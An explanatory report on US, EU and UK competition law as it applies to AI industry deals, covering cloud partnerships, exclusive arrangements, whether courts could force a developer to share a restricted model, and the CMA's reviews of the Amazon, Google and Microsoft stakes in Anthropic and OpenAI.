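Illumina makes the DNA sequencing machines that laboratories use to develop blood tests that screen for many cancers at once. It founded Grail, a developer of such tests, but its stake later fell to about 12 percent. In 2020 Illumina agreed to buy the rest in a deal valued at $7.1 billion.

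The FTC argued that Illumina could charge Grail's competitors more, delay their access to new machines or give them poor technical support. The competitors could not switch, because no other company's machines were good enough. Illumina already had some reason to favour Grail, but the acquisition would raise its share of Grail's profits from 12 percent to 100 percent. In 2023 the commissioners ordered Illumina to sell Grail.

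The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the order that December but accepted most of the reasoning. The court found enough evidence that Illumina had the ability and the incentive to foreclose Grail's competitors, even though they were still developing their tests and Illumina had not yet harmed them.

The mistake concerned Illumina's "Open Offer", a 12-year contract that promised test developers the same prices and access as Grail. The commissioners had required Illumina to show that the offer would fully restore the competition lost in the merger. The judges said Illumina only had to show that the offer reduced the harm enough that it was no longer substantial. They sent the case back for the FTC to decide that, but two days later Illumina announced that it would divest Grail, as the European Commission had also ordered. Nobody therefore ruled on whether the offer met the judges'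 standard.

### Microsoft and Activision

Microsoft agreed in January 2022 to pay $68.7 billion for Activision Blizzard, which makes the Call of Duty games. The FTC feared that Microsoft would withhold the games from Sony's PlayStation, a rival to Microsoft's Xbox, or offer worse versions there. It had a similar concern about services that stream games over the internet.

Microsoft signed 10-year deals with its competitors Nintendo, Nvidia and several other streaming companies, and offered one to Sony. In July 2023 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to halt Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard. She noted that the FTC had obtained nearly a million documents and could not point to one that contradicted Microsoft's promise to keep Call of Duty on PlayStation. She also found too little support for the FTC economist's assumption about how many PlayStation players would switch to Xbox.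 An appeals court upheld her decision in 2025.

That assumption corresponds to the fraction of users who switch in the earlier worked example. In both the AT&T and Microsoft cases, the government failed to persuade the judge that its figure was right.

Britain's CMA wanted more than promises, so it cleared Microsoft's purchase of Activision only after Microsoft agreed that Ubisoft, another games company, would get Activision's streaming rights in most of the world. The aim was to keep Microsoft from deciding who received them.

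### What a promise to rivals is worth

In these rulings, judges gave a lot of weight to contracts that guarantee supply, even when the company offered them only after an authority objected. They found promises to rivals most persuasive when the promises lasted many years and rivals could enforce them without the government's help. Judges also look at the company's reputation and ordinary business incentives. In 2022 a judge let UnitedHealth buy Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims for UnitedHealth's competitors. He thought UnitedHealth would protect the competitors' data because it would lose too much business by misusing it.

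Cloud providers could make the same argument about what they learn from rival developers. It would be less convincing if the authority had documents like those in the FTC's study, which showed a provider using such information in business decisions.

OpenAI's right to sell through any cloud would help Microsoft in court, but it is weaker than Turner's offer because it is a contract between the two partners. They could change it again, and Google or Oracle could not sue to enforce it. *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) reports that Google now has its own agreement. In October 2026 OpenAI agreed to sell its models and Codex coding tools through Google's cloud, so customers of all three major US clouds can choose them. The length of that agreement is not public.

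### Exclusive dealing

A contract can be illegal even if neither party owns shares in the other. In the leading case, *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), a power company had promised to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. The Supreme Court said a judge should identify the product, then the area in which sellers compete for the buyer's business, and then ask whether the contract closes a substantial share of that market to competitors. The coal contract closed less than 1 percent, so the Court found it lawful.

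"Substantial" has no fixed meaning, but an appeals court wrote in the 2001 Microsoft case that a plaintiff usually needs to show that roughly 40 or 50 percent of the market is closed off to rivals, and that less may be enough against a monopolist. Courts also consider the contract's length and how easily customers can get around it. The Clayton Act's ban on exclusive dealing covers only goods, so a challenge to a cloud contract would probably rely on the more general Sherman Act.

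The 2024 ruling against Google shows that a preference can count as exclusive. Google handled about 90 percent of US searches and in 2021 paid more than $26 billion to companies such as Apple and Samsung, mostly to be the default search engine on their devices and browsers. Users could switch, but few did. Judge Amit Mehta found that these contracts covered about half of all US searches and deprived competitors of the data they needed to improve. Google argued that it had won the contracts because its search engine was better. Mehta accepted that it was the best, but found that the contracts had helped Google keep its monopoly.

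In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from exclusive contracts for its search engine and its Gemini AI app, but let it keep paying for placement. Google has appealed.

### The merger guidelines

The FTC and the Justice Department published their current merger guidelines in December 2023. After the change of administration, Ferguson (2025) told FTC staff in *Merger Guidelines* to keep using them, and in July 2026 Chambers still described them as shaping reviews. Merger guidelines do not bind judges, but the law firm Jones Day (2023) notes that courts have traditionally found them persuasive.

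Guideline 5 covers mergers that could limit rivals' access to an input they need. Like the UK and EU authorities, the agencies consider whether the merged company would have the ability and incentive to limit access. They also consider whether it would see its rivals' confidential information. They generally infer market power if the company has more than half of the market for the input, but they can still challenge a deal when its share is smaller. Businesses can buy strong models from at least three developers, so the agencies would probably have to prove market power directly.

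Guideline 11 is about partial ownership, and it matches the AI deals well. The agencies list three ways in which a minority stake can cause harm:

- The investor can influence the other company, for example through votes, board seats or other rights.
- The investor has less reason to compete with a company whose profits it shares.
- The investor gains access to the other company's sensitive information.

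Only one of the three depends on influence, so Google's 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic would raise a question under the guideline even if Google had no say in how Anthropic is run.

### Azure's head start

Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI's products ship first on Azure. A plaintiff could challenge that clause as an unreasonable agreement, or Microsoft's shareholding under the Clayton Act. Neither claim would require the plaintiff to make the much harder argument that a company must deal with its rivals.

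A plaintiff challenging the clause would first have to define a market, such as frontier models that businesses buy through a cloud. It would then need launch dates showing how long other clouds wait, and evidence that some customers chose Azure because of the delay and stayed. Finally, it would have to show higher prices, worse products or less choice, not just lost sales at one competitor.

If OpenAI's newest models make up 30 percent of spending in that market, a new version comes out every three months, and Azure has each one to itself for the first month, the clause closes about 10 percent of the market to rivals. Even if Azure had each model to itself until the next one replaced it, the clause would close only 30 percent, still below the usual threshold. A plaintiff could make a stronger case by showing that customers stay for years with the first cloud to offer a model, much as users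 rarely changed Google's defaults.

Recent sales do not help the plaintiff. OpenAI (2026) said on 1 December that, in less than six months on Amazon's Bedrock platform, its models had grown faster there than any other provider's. Google's customers can pay for OpenAI's models with money they have already committed to Google. Microsoft would also have a justification, since it financed OpenAI before most others would.

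The main obstacle to a claim against the shareholding is proving that it led to the preferential access. The du Pont majority concluded that du Pont's shares in GM had helped it win GM's business. Microsoft negotiated its head start in a contract and might have obtained it without owning a stake. Internal documents linking the investment to the priority access would matter most, as Raskob's report did in the 1957 case.

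### Amazon's exclusive right to Frontier

Amazon has the right to be the only outside cloud that distributes OpenAI Frontier, the platform for managing AI agents. Here a supplier has promised to use one distributor, whereas in *Tampa Electric* a customer promised to use one supplier. US courts usually accept exclusive distribution agreements. Since *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), they have recognised that limiting competition among sellers of one brand can help that brand compete with others, for example by giving the distributor a reason to promote it.

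The plaintiff would therefore need to show that Frontier has no good substitutes. That would be difficult while other companies sell tools for managing agents and OpenAI sells Frontier directly. Courts rarely treat one company's product as its own market. Google or Microsoft would also make an awkward plaintiff, since each has its own agent products and can resell OpenAI's models.

The investment could strengthen the claim in one respect, because courts worry less about exclusivity that a party can easily end. Amazon's later $35 billion depended on the cloud partnership continuing, so leaving would have been extremely expensive for OpenAI while that money was unpaid. A plaintiff would want to know how much Amazon has since paid, how long the exclusivity lasts and whether OpenAI can end it without ending the rest of the deal. None of this is public, so the plaintiff would probably have to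 sue and survive a motion to dismiss to find out.

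## Could a court order a developer to share its model?

A US court almost certainly would not order a developer to supply a model to a company it had never dealt with. A European court or competition authority might, if the developer were dominant and had already opened the model to other businesses. In either case, a claimant could realistically expect only paid access through an API. An order to hand over the weights is much less likely, because the developer could never take them back.

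A claim that a developer must share its model relies on the concept of an essential facility, an asset that rivals need in order to compete and cannot reproduce. Such a claim is harder to win than a challenge to a contract or a shareholding, because the developer may have done no more than refuse a customer.

### Bridges, power lines and ski lifts

The U.S. Department of Justice traces the general right to choose one's customers to the Supreme Court's 1919 *Colgate* decision, which protected a private trader's choice as long as the trader was not trying to create or keep a monopoly. The exceptions come from a handful of cases in which a company controlled something its rivals needed and kept them from using it.

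In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), a group of railroads had bought the bridges, ferry and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. The Supreme Court let the group keep them, but only if it admitted other railroads on equal terms. The owners were competitors acting together, which made the case easier than one against a single company.

*Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973) concerned a single company, which sold electricity in small towns in the Upper Midwest. When some towns set up their own electricity systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power to them over its lines. The Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal monopolisation.

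A federal appeals court turned the doctrine into a test in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), after AT&T refused to connect some of MCI's long-distance services to its local telephone networks. The claimant has to show four things:

- A monopolist controls the essential facility.
- A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
- Providing it would be feasible.

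In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen and had for years sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. The company then offered Highlands a much smaller share of the revenue, and when Highlands refused, it ended the ticket. Highlands tried to create a substitute by buying the company's lift tickets at full retail price, but the company would not sell them. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the larger company had given up profitable sales without a convincing business reason. As *ICANN and Antitrust* points out, the Court avoided the language of essential facilities, so it did not have to determine how much competition depended on the joint ticket.

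### How *Trinko* narrowed the doctrine

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon was slow to connect its rivals, though a 1996 law required it to connect them. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim and described *Aspen* as at or near the outer limit of liability. It neither adopted nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine, but said the doctrine applies only when access is unavailable, and Verizon's rivals could get access through the regulators.

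The U.S. Supreme Court saw two differences between Verizon and the ski company. The ski company refused to sell its rival Highlands something it already sold to the public, while Verizon's rivals wanted parts of its network that it had never offered to consumers. The ski company also refused to sell to Highlands at its own retail price, which suggested that it expected to earn more once Highlands was weaker.

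All one-sided refusals to deal now face a single standard that is "virtually impossible to satisfy", according to *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022). Claimants have had more success when a refusal is only part of the conduct they challenge. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026) highlights three appeals court rulings since 2020. In one, the judges rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended claims based on a duty to deal with rivals. *Big Tech's Refusal-To-Deal Defense Hits A Wall* (Koenig, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, Live Nation and CoStar all failed to have claims about locking in customers treated as refusals to deal.

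A company refused access to a model would therefore have a stronger case in the US if it could show that an agreement or condition lay behind the refusal. For example, if a developer had promised a shareholder not to supply the shareholder's competitors, the claimant could challenge that promise and avoid *Trinko*.

### The European cases

Article 102, one of the EU's main competition rules, prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. EU courts at first ordered access only in unusual circumstances, then gradually made it easier to get.

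In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and the UK refused to let a publisher print their programme listings in a weekly guide to all channels. Each broadcaster published only its own listings, so viewers could not buy a combined guide. The Court of Justice held that the refusal was an abuse, partly because it blocked a new product that people wanted.

*Bronner* (1998) set a stricter test. A small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger competitor's national home-delivery service. The Court said the service had to be indispensable. It was not, because newspapers could also reach readers through shops, kiosks and the post. The publisher could not succeed just by showing that it was too small to run its own delivery service. It would have had to show that a second service was not viable even for a publisher with a circulation as large as its competitor's.

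In *IMS Health* (2004), a company wanted to use a competitor's copyrighted map, which divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting medicine sales. The Court said a company seeking a licence must intend to offer something new, not just copy what the owner already sells.

The 2007 *Microsoft* judgment loosened these conditions. Microsoft had withheld information that makers of server software needed to work smoothly with Windows. The EU's General Court accepted that a refusal could meet the new-product condition by limiting technical development, even if it did not block a specific new product. The court also did not require that rivals face complete elimination, because a marginal presence in a niche is not effective competition.

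In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the Court of Justice limited *Bronner* to outright refusals. A dominant company that gives access on unfair terms can break the law even if the input is not indispensable.

The case most relevant to AI models began in 2018, when the energy company Enel asked Google to make Enel's app for finding car chargers work with Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, at first because it had no template for such apps and later because of security and limited resources. Google released a trial template while the Italian competition authority was investigating, according to Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025). The authority still fined Google more than €102 million in 2021.

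Enel's app had continued to do well without Android Auto, as Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) notes, so Enel could hardly have passed the *Bronner* test. It did not have to, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), because Google had built the platform for other companies to use. Enel only needed to show that access would make its app more attractive and that the refusal could hinder competition. Google could still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop a template within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate fee for it.

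The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (September 2026) apply the strict test only to an input that a company developed solely for its own use. The guidelines do not bind the courts. Abbott, in Truth on the Market's *Competing Too Well* (2026), criticises them for giving the Commission too much discretion.

### A startup asks for Mythos

Suppose a security startup asks Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Anthropic refuses, while a larger competitor already has the model through Project Glasswing. The startup sues in the US and Europe.

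A company seeking such an order against Anthropic would first have to show that Anthropic was dominant. Anthropic received 40 percent of businesses' spending on models at the end of 2025, against 27 percent for OpenAI and 21 percent for Google, according to Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites these figures. The European Commission normally treats a lasting share of 50 percent or more as proof of dominance, and considers dominance unlikely below 40 percent. US courts usually require a share well over half.

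The startup could argue for a narrower market, such as models that find and exploit software flaws about as well as skilled experts. Anthropic may have been the only supplier in that market in April, but OpenAI had its own restricted model by late June. The Commission accepts that high market shares mean less in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, because those shares may not last. A lead of less than three months would probably not be enough to show dominance.

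Anthropic's investors could strengthen the startup's case a little. The European Commission counts preferential access to inputs as a barrier to entry, so Anthropic's computing capacity from Amazon and Google would be some evidence that newcomers could not catch up. EU law also recognises collective dominance, in which several companies are dominant together because of structural or contractual links. Anthropic and OpenAI share some investors, but this is only a weak link because none of those investors is known to control either developer.

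The startup would also have to explain what Anthropic gained by refusing. AT&T and Otter Tail competed with the companies they refused. In April the startup's main competitor was another Anthropic customer, so Anthropic had little to gain from choosing between them. It had more to gain after August, when it put Mythos 5 into its own security product, Claude Security. EU law also prohibits dominant companies from putting some customers at a competitive disadvantage by treating equivalent customers differently. That rule fits the startup's complaint better than the rule on refusal to supply, but it also applies only to dominant companies.

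### Could the startup use another model?

Under *Bronner*, the startup would lose if it could get a real substitute, even a less convenient one. It also could not rely on being too small to train a model like Mythos, because the test is whether a company comparable to Anthropic could train one, and OpenAI and Google plainly could.

However, if the other developers with a similar model also refuse the startup, it cannot get the input anywhere, which makes the input look indispensable. But the more developers have such a model, the harder it is to show that any one of them is dominant. The startup could therefore lose its case even though no company would sell it what it needs.

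A court order would probably also come too late to help the startup. An open-weight model would probably match Mythos Preview by about the end of the year, given how far such models lag in cybersecurity. Fideres' *The AI boom is following a familiar script* similarly describes the best model's lead over the next one as usually narrow and short. Anthropic let security companies of any size apply for Mythos in October. Lawsuits take much longer. MCI sued AT&T in 1974 and got its appeal ruling nine years later, and Enel waited about seven years for a ruling from the Court of Justice.

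The startup would therefore need a temporary order within weeks. US judges are reluctant to force a company to start supplying someone before trial, and the Commission can order interim measures but has done so very rarely. The startup might do better to define the facility as early access to each of Anthropic's restricted models, since a company that always gets access six months late could lose customers every time. That argument would work only if Anthropic kept its lead.

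The startup would also need to show that it had been meaningfully denied access. A US court might decide that the weaker models available to vetted security teams in April were sufficient access. Under the broader European test, the startup could argue that having only the weaker models put it at a disadvantage to its competitor, but it would need evidence that this could hurt competition and not just its own sales.

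### Is access practicable?

The startup's easiest point to prove is that sharing is feasible. A developer that already serves more than 50 organisations through an API can usually add one more, whereas a railway bridge can carry only so many trains. Anthropic had also set a price for participants after their free usage, so the court would not have to set one, which judges dislike doing. The Supreme Court warned in *Trinko* that forced sharing would turn judges into planners of an industry they don't understand well.

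Anthropic could reply that it was short of computing capacity, or that each new user needed careful vetting. The startup could offer to pay for the vetting. In the Android Auto case, the Court of Justice likewise allowed Google to ask for a contribution that reflected the cost of the work and left it a reasonable profit.

The legal position is different when a government orders a developer to restrict access. While US export controls restricted Mythos 5 in June 2026, no American court could reasonably have blamed Anthropic for complying. Article 102 does not apply to conduct that legislation requires, but it is less clear whether an EU court would treat another country's order the same way.

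### Security as a defence

A developer in this position would rely mainly on security as its defence. The EU courts accept security as a justification, but the developer must prove it, and the restriction must be proportionate. The defence fails if a milder measure would have protected the public just as well.

Anthropic had a good argument for restricting access in April, since an attacker could have used the model before defenders had fixed their software, and a startup with weak security might have had its access stolen. Claude Security and the October access levels would make that argument harder, because the startup could ask why it wasn't offered one of these options sooner. Anthropic could plausibly say that it needed several months of experience to design them.

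EU law also limits who may decide that something is dangerous. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns said it had excluded competitors' nails because they were unsafe. The EU court answered that judging safety was the job of the safety authorities. The European Commission applies this reasoning to public-interest defences in general, and expects the objective to be set by legislation, non-binding official guidance or an impartial standard. Anthropic's position is stronger than Hilti's because it was limiting dangerous uses of its own product, while Hilti was judging its competitors' products. But Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners before any outside standard existed.

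Admitting shareholders would not by itself defeat the defence, since the shareholders among the named Glasswing partners also had plausible security reasons for being included. The startup would need a comparison, such as a shareholder that was admitted even though its software was as little used and its controls as weak as the startup's. It would also want Anthropic's internal documents about how it selected partners. In an earlier case against the drug company AstraZeneca, the EU court rejected a justification partly because no internal document supported it and the company had behaved differently in different countries. A similar mismatch between Anthropic's stated criteria and its choices would suggest that security was a pretext.

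Conflicts of interest could make the developer's position worse. The Commission regards some conduct as harmful by its very nature and therefore extremely difficult to justify. This includes a dominant company setting the rules for a market in which it also competes, when those rules are not transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory and so let it exclude competitors at its discretion. The rule comes from the 2023 European Super League judgment, in which the court criticised football's governing bodies for holding such powers over rival competitions. The comparison has some basis because Anthropic now vets security companies and also sells a security product. But Anthropic controls access to its own model, not to the whole market for security software.

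US courts have no equivalent list of justifications. A developer would offer security as its business reason, and after *Trinko* it would rarely need to prove much. The one limit comes from a 1978 case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition made buildings unsafe. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. A developer can therefore argue that a particular customer might misuse a model, but not that the public is safer with fewer competitors in the security business.

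### If the startup had access and lost it

A startup that had used Mythos for months and then lost it would be in a much stronger position in both places. In the US, it could cite *Aspen* and argue that Anthropic had ended a profitable relationship, but it would still need to show that Anthropic sacrificed short-term profits by doing so. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Microsoft had withdrawn some Windows programming interfaces from Novell, whose WordPerfect competed with Microsoft's own word processor. Novell lost on appeal because Microsoft had not sacrificed short-term profits. A developer short of computing capacity could make the same defence, since it could immediately sell the freed capacity to someone else.

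EU law gives existing customers more protection. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), a chemical company stopped supplying an Italian manufacturer with the raw material for a tuberculosis drug after deciding to make the drug itself. The Court of Justice found that this was an abuse of a dominant position. The case would look very similar if a dominant model developer launched an application and then cut off a customer with a competing application, provided the customer had behaved normally.

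Whether the customer behaved normally could depend on the contract. Brookings notes that Anthropic's ban on building competing products could cover applications as well as models. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. If a developer's own products now cover coding, law, finance and security, a broad ban on competing products could put almost any customer in breach of contract. An EU authority could challenge the clause as an unfair condition of access.

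The table assumes that the startup has proved dominance, which would be the hardest part.

| The startup's situation | US | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It never had the restricted model | Very little chance | Possible if the court decides that the developer built the model for others to use; otherwise the strict *Bronner* test applies |
| It had the model and lost it | Possible if the developer gave up profits and has no better explanation | Stronger, especially if the developer now competes with it |
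| The developer refuses it a model on public sale | Similar to *Aspen* if the developer turns down its own retail price | Possible without proving that the model is indispensable |
| It gets the model late or with tighter limits | Weak, since *Trinko* rejected a complaint about slow service | Possible, since *Slovak Telekom* covers unfair terms |

The top row is the most uncertain in Europe. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic makes models mainly to sell access to them. The startup could therefore argue that it was asking to join a platform that Anthropic had already opened to others, like Android Auto. Anthropic would reply that it had deliberately kept this model off the market. If the startup's argument succeeded, a developer that shared a dangerous model with 50 organisations would have a broader duty to share it than one that kept it to itself. That could discourage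 limited releases, including those that help defenders.

A partner with a parity clause would also be better off than the startup, because under the guidelines a dominant company that breaks a contractual duty to give access cannot rely on the strict test.

### Are models or chips essential facilities?

Scholars disagree about whether the essential facilities doctrine is worth using. CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Facilities* (2023) calls it a generally recognised basis for liability. Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, doubts that it is a separate doctrine because courts apply it so rarely. He calls it "too useful to be useful" because he worries that people can describe anything they want access to as essential.

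Guggenberger wants to revive the doctrine for digital markets, where competitors may depend on a platform they cannot reasonably duplicate. He argues that critics exaggerate how hard it would be for courts to administer access and overlook the harm of leaving monopolies alone. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek argue for non-discriminatory access to the leading AI models and think the doctrine can be a suitable tool. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites concentration at several layers of the industry as a reason to intervene. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* goes further and calls models the essential infrastructure of this century.

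Frontier models can be infrastructure without any one of them being an essential facility, because businesses do not all need the same model. Brookings suggested in March 2026 that a developer's refusal might not exclude anyone, because application companies could switch to another American developer or a cheaper Chinese open model. Switching is still possible for most applications. The essential facilities doctrine could become more relevant if one developer got far ahead and stayed there, or if all the leading developers refused the same kind of customer.

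*Monopolization in Generative AI Market* looks instead at computing power, and warns that companies already dominant in chips, cloud computing and operating systems could control AI by refusing access. It proposes changing antitrust law, which suggests that existing law is not enough. The case for ordering a provider to share computing capacity is weak under the current tests. Even the largest cloud provider has only about a quarter of the market, and developers can rent from several others. Capacity is also scarcer than access to a finished model, so an order to serve one developer might take chips away from another. The case would be stronger against a provider that had spare capacity and refused only the rivals of a developer it part-owned.

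### Would forced sharing discourage investment?

In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court was cautious about forced sharing mainly because it reduces the incentive to invest, which is also the main argument for exclusive rights. Rivals also have less reason to build their own version if they can use somebody else's. This is a serious objection in AI, where one model can cost billions of dollars and be out of date within a year.

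Zapata Sevilla (2024), in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, develops the argument for Europe. He expects the market for general-purpose models to become concentrated, but thinks the hope of using a model to enter new markets is one reason developers invest in improving it. Some scholars reply that large technology companies have already earned enough from their older monopolies to recover their costs. Zapata Sevilla answers that these companies also take losses, as with Windows Phone and Google Plus. He would find a refusal to share a model abusive only if excluding competitors were the sole explanation for it. Under that test, our security startup would almost certainly lose, because security is a plausible explanation for the refusal.

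A developer ordered to share its model could still charge for it, which weakens the investment objection. If the startup paid the same price as the Glasswing partners, Anthropic would earn more from Mythos. It would lose only any premium that it or its investors could earn by keeping the startup out, and there is no public sign that Glasswing partners paid one. An order that also forced the price down would be much more harmful.

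The objection also depends on what the claimant wants to do with the model. Lemley and Wansley, cited in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), would let technology monopolists refuse to supply direct competitors in their core market, but not companies that compete with them in a downstream one. By that standard, Anthropic could refuse OpenAI, which might use Claude to improve a competing model, but would have to supply the startup if it were a monopolist. The distinction makes sense because a security product does not replace the model it runs on. It is harder to apply when a customer uses a model's answers to train its own model.

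Access can also encourage investment by others. In its case against Microsoft, the Commission concluded that new products from the rest of the industry would outweigh any loss of innovation by Microsoft. Both that benefit and the investment that sharing might deter are difficult to measure in advance. The Court of Justice avoided the calculation in Android Auto by reasoning that a company which builds a platform for others has already decided that sharing it is in its interest. That reasoning fits ordinary API models well, but it is less convincing for restricted models, which the developer has decided are too dangerous to sell to everyone.

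## What have competition authorities decided about the AI partnerships?

No competition authority is publicly known to have blocked or approved a cloud provider's partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. Authorities in the UK, Germany and the EU examined whether merger law let them review these deals and concluded that it did not. None of them decided whether the deals harmed competition, so the outcomes were not clearances. In the US, the FTC studied the partnerships without judging their legality, and a judge dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT subscribers against Microsoft.

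### The UK's three conditions

The CMA's decisions on Amazon, Google and Microsoft explain the most, because its staff read contracts and internal documents. UK law lets the CMA review a deal only if it meets three conditions:

- Control: one company has gained at least material influence over another, or has moved up to a higher level of control. A company with material influence can affect the other's commercial policy. With de facto control it can determine that policy, and with legal control it normally has a majority of the votes.
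- Size: the target sells enough in the UK (more than £70 million a year under the 2024 rules), or the two companies together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service there.
- Time: no more than four months have passed since the deal took effect or the important facts came out, whichever was later.

The table shows how far the CMA got with each partnership.

| Partnership and date of decision | Control | Size | Time |
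| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Not decided | Not met | Not decided |
| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover test not met; share of supply not decided | Not decided |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Not decided | Too late to review the 2019 deal |

### Amazon and Anthropic

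Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic when the CMA looked at the deal. Besides reselling Claude, Amazon had a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*. It could also consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. If there was a potential change of control over Anthropic, Amazon had a right to early notice so that it could make a counteroffer within a set period.

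FTC staff described a right to consult in "at least one" partnership, without naming the companies. The CMA's decisions show that both Amazon and Google had such a right. Amazon's right to make a counteroffer may have mattered more, because a company thinking of buying Anthropic would know that Amazon could bid against it. It is unclear whether the counteroffer right survived Anthropic's stock market listing.

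The CMA considered whether these rights together gave Amazon material influence, but it did not need to decide because the deal failed the size test. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the two companies together did not supply 25 percent of any product or service in the UK.

That reason probably no longer applies. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic has grown far faster and very likely sells more than that in the UK each year. If the CMA reviewed Amazon's later investments, it would have to decide whether Amazon has influence over Anthropic, a question it left open.

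### Google and Anthropic

The decision on Google depended on whether it had influence over Anthropic. Google's agreements to supply computing capacity and resell Claude were not exclusive. Its consultation right came from a side letter, a private agreement that adds to the main investment contracts, which the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that the authority learned of these rights only on 18 April 2024, about 18 months later, while it was investigating Amazon.

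The CMA blacked out two other entries in its list of Google's rights under the letter. The companies signed the latest version of the letter in August 2024, two months after the CMA sent Google its first questions. They may have changed the terms in response, but the published decision does not show what changed.

The CMA gave several reasons for finding that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no board seat, and as far as Anthropic knew, none of the trustees who elect some of its directors had ever worked for Google. Anthropic also bought computing capacity from both Amazon and Google, sold Claude through several channels and raised money from a range of investors, so it did not depend on any one of them. Internal documents from Google and Anthropic showed that their frequent contact was mostly about technical matters. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic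 deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

The internal documents are the best evidence, because they show how the companies behaved as well as what the contracts allowed. A weaker reason the CMA gave is that other investors had the same or similar consultation rights and their interests might differ from Google's. Amazon and Google probably agree on some questions, such as whether Anthropic should offer its direct customers lower prices than the cloud marketplaces charge, and on those questions two investors with the same right could reinforce each other.

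The CMA also limited its decision to the partnership "in its current form". Since then, Google's investment in Anthropic and Anthropic's spending commitments on Google's cloud have both grown more than tenfold.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA had twice before decided not to investigate Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2019 it saw no need because the AI sector was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about the new contracts that came with its $10 billion investment. The CMA decided against an investigation because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since July 2019 and the 2023 contracts did not change this. By then it was years too late to review the 2019 deal.

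Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 led the CMA to reconsider. Microsoft's role in the episode suggested that its influence over OpenAI might have increased to de facto control, which would count as a new event with a new time limit. The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023 and spent almost 15 months examining whether Microsoft could determine OpenAI's commercial policy.

Microsoft acknowledged during the CMA's inquiry that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The admission did little harm to its case, because influence dating from then fell outside the time limit for a review. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs", which the CMA redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The two companies were changing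 their computing contracts around then, so OpenAI may have had its own reasons to stress its dependence on Microsoft.

Microsoft had few formal rights over how OpenAI was run. The 2019 and 2021 contracts let it appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 contracts dropped the right. The CMA nevertheless found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. Microsoft also had regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers.

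The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced, but not driven, the events of November 2023, when OpenAI dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. It found that the board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, and that Microsoft had very little direct contact with board members afterwards. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but the staff's threat to leave also mattered. Microsoft gave its views on the new board only through Altman, and they were not decisive.

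The CMA found that Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and services. The two companies loosened the exclusivity of that supply in January 2025, but the CMA thought Microsoft could still use it to exert "a high degree of influence".

However, there was also evidence that OpenAI often acted against Microsoft's interests. It launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own customers, connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, and found other investors and computing suppliers. The CMA concluded that Microsoft used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own objectives but could not dictate those plans.

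This outcome shows a gap in UK law. The CMA accepted that material influence ranges from fairly weak to nearly controlling, and it placed Microsoft near the top of that range. But the law lets it review only a move from one level to the next, not an increase within a level. An investor can therefore take a small stake in a young company, wait four months and then greatly increase its influence without review, as long as it stops short of control.

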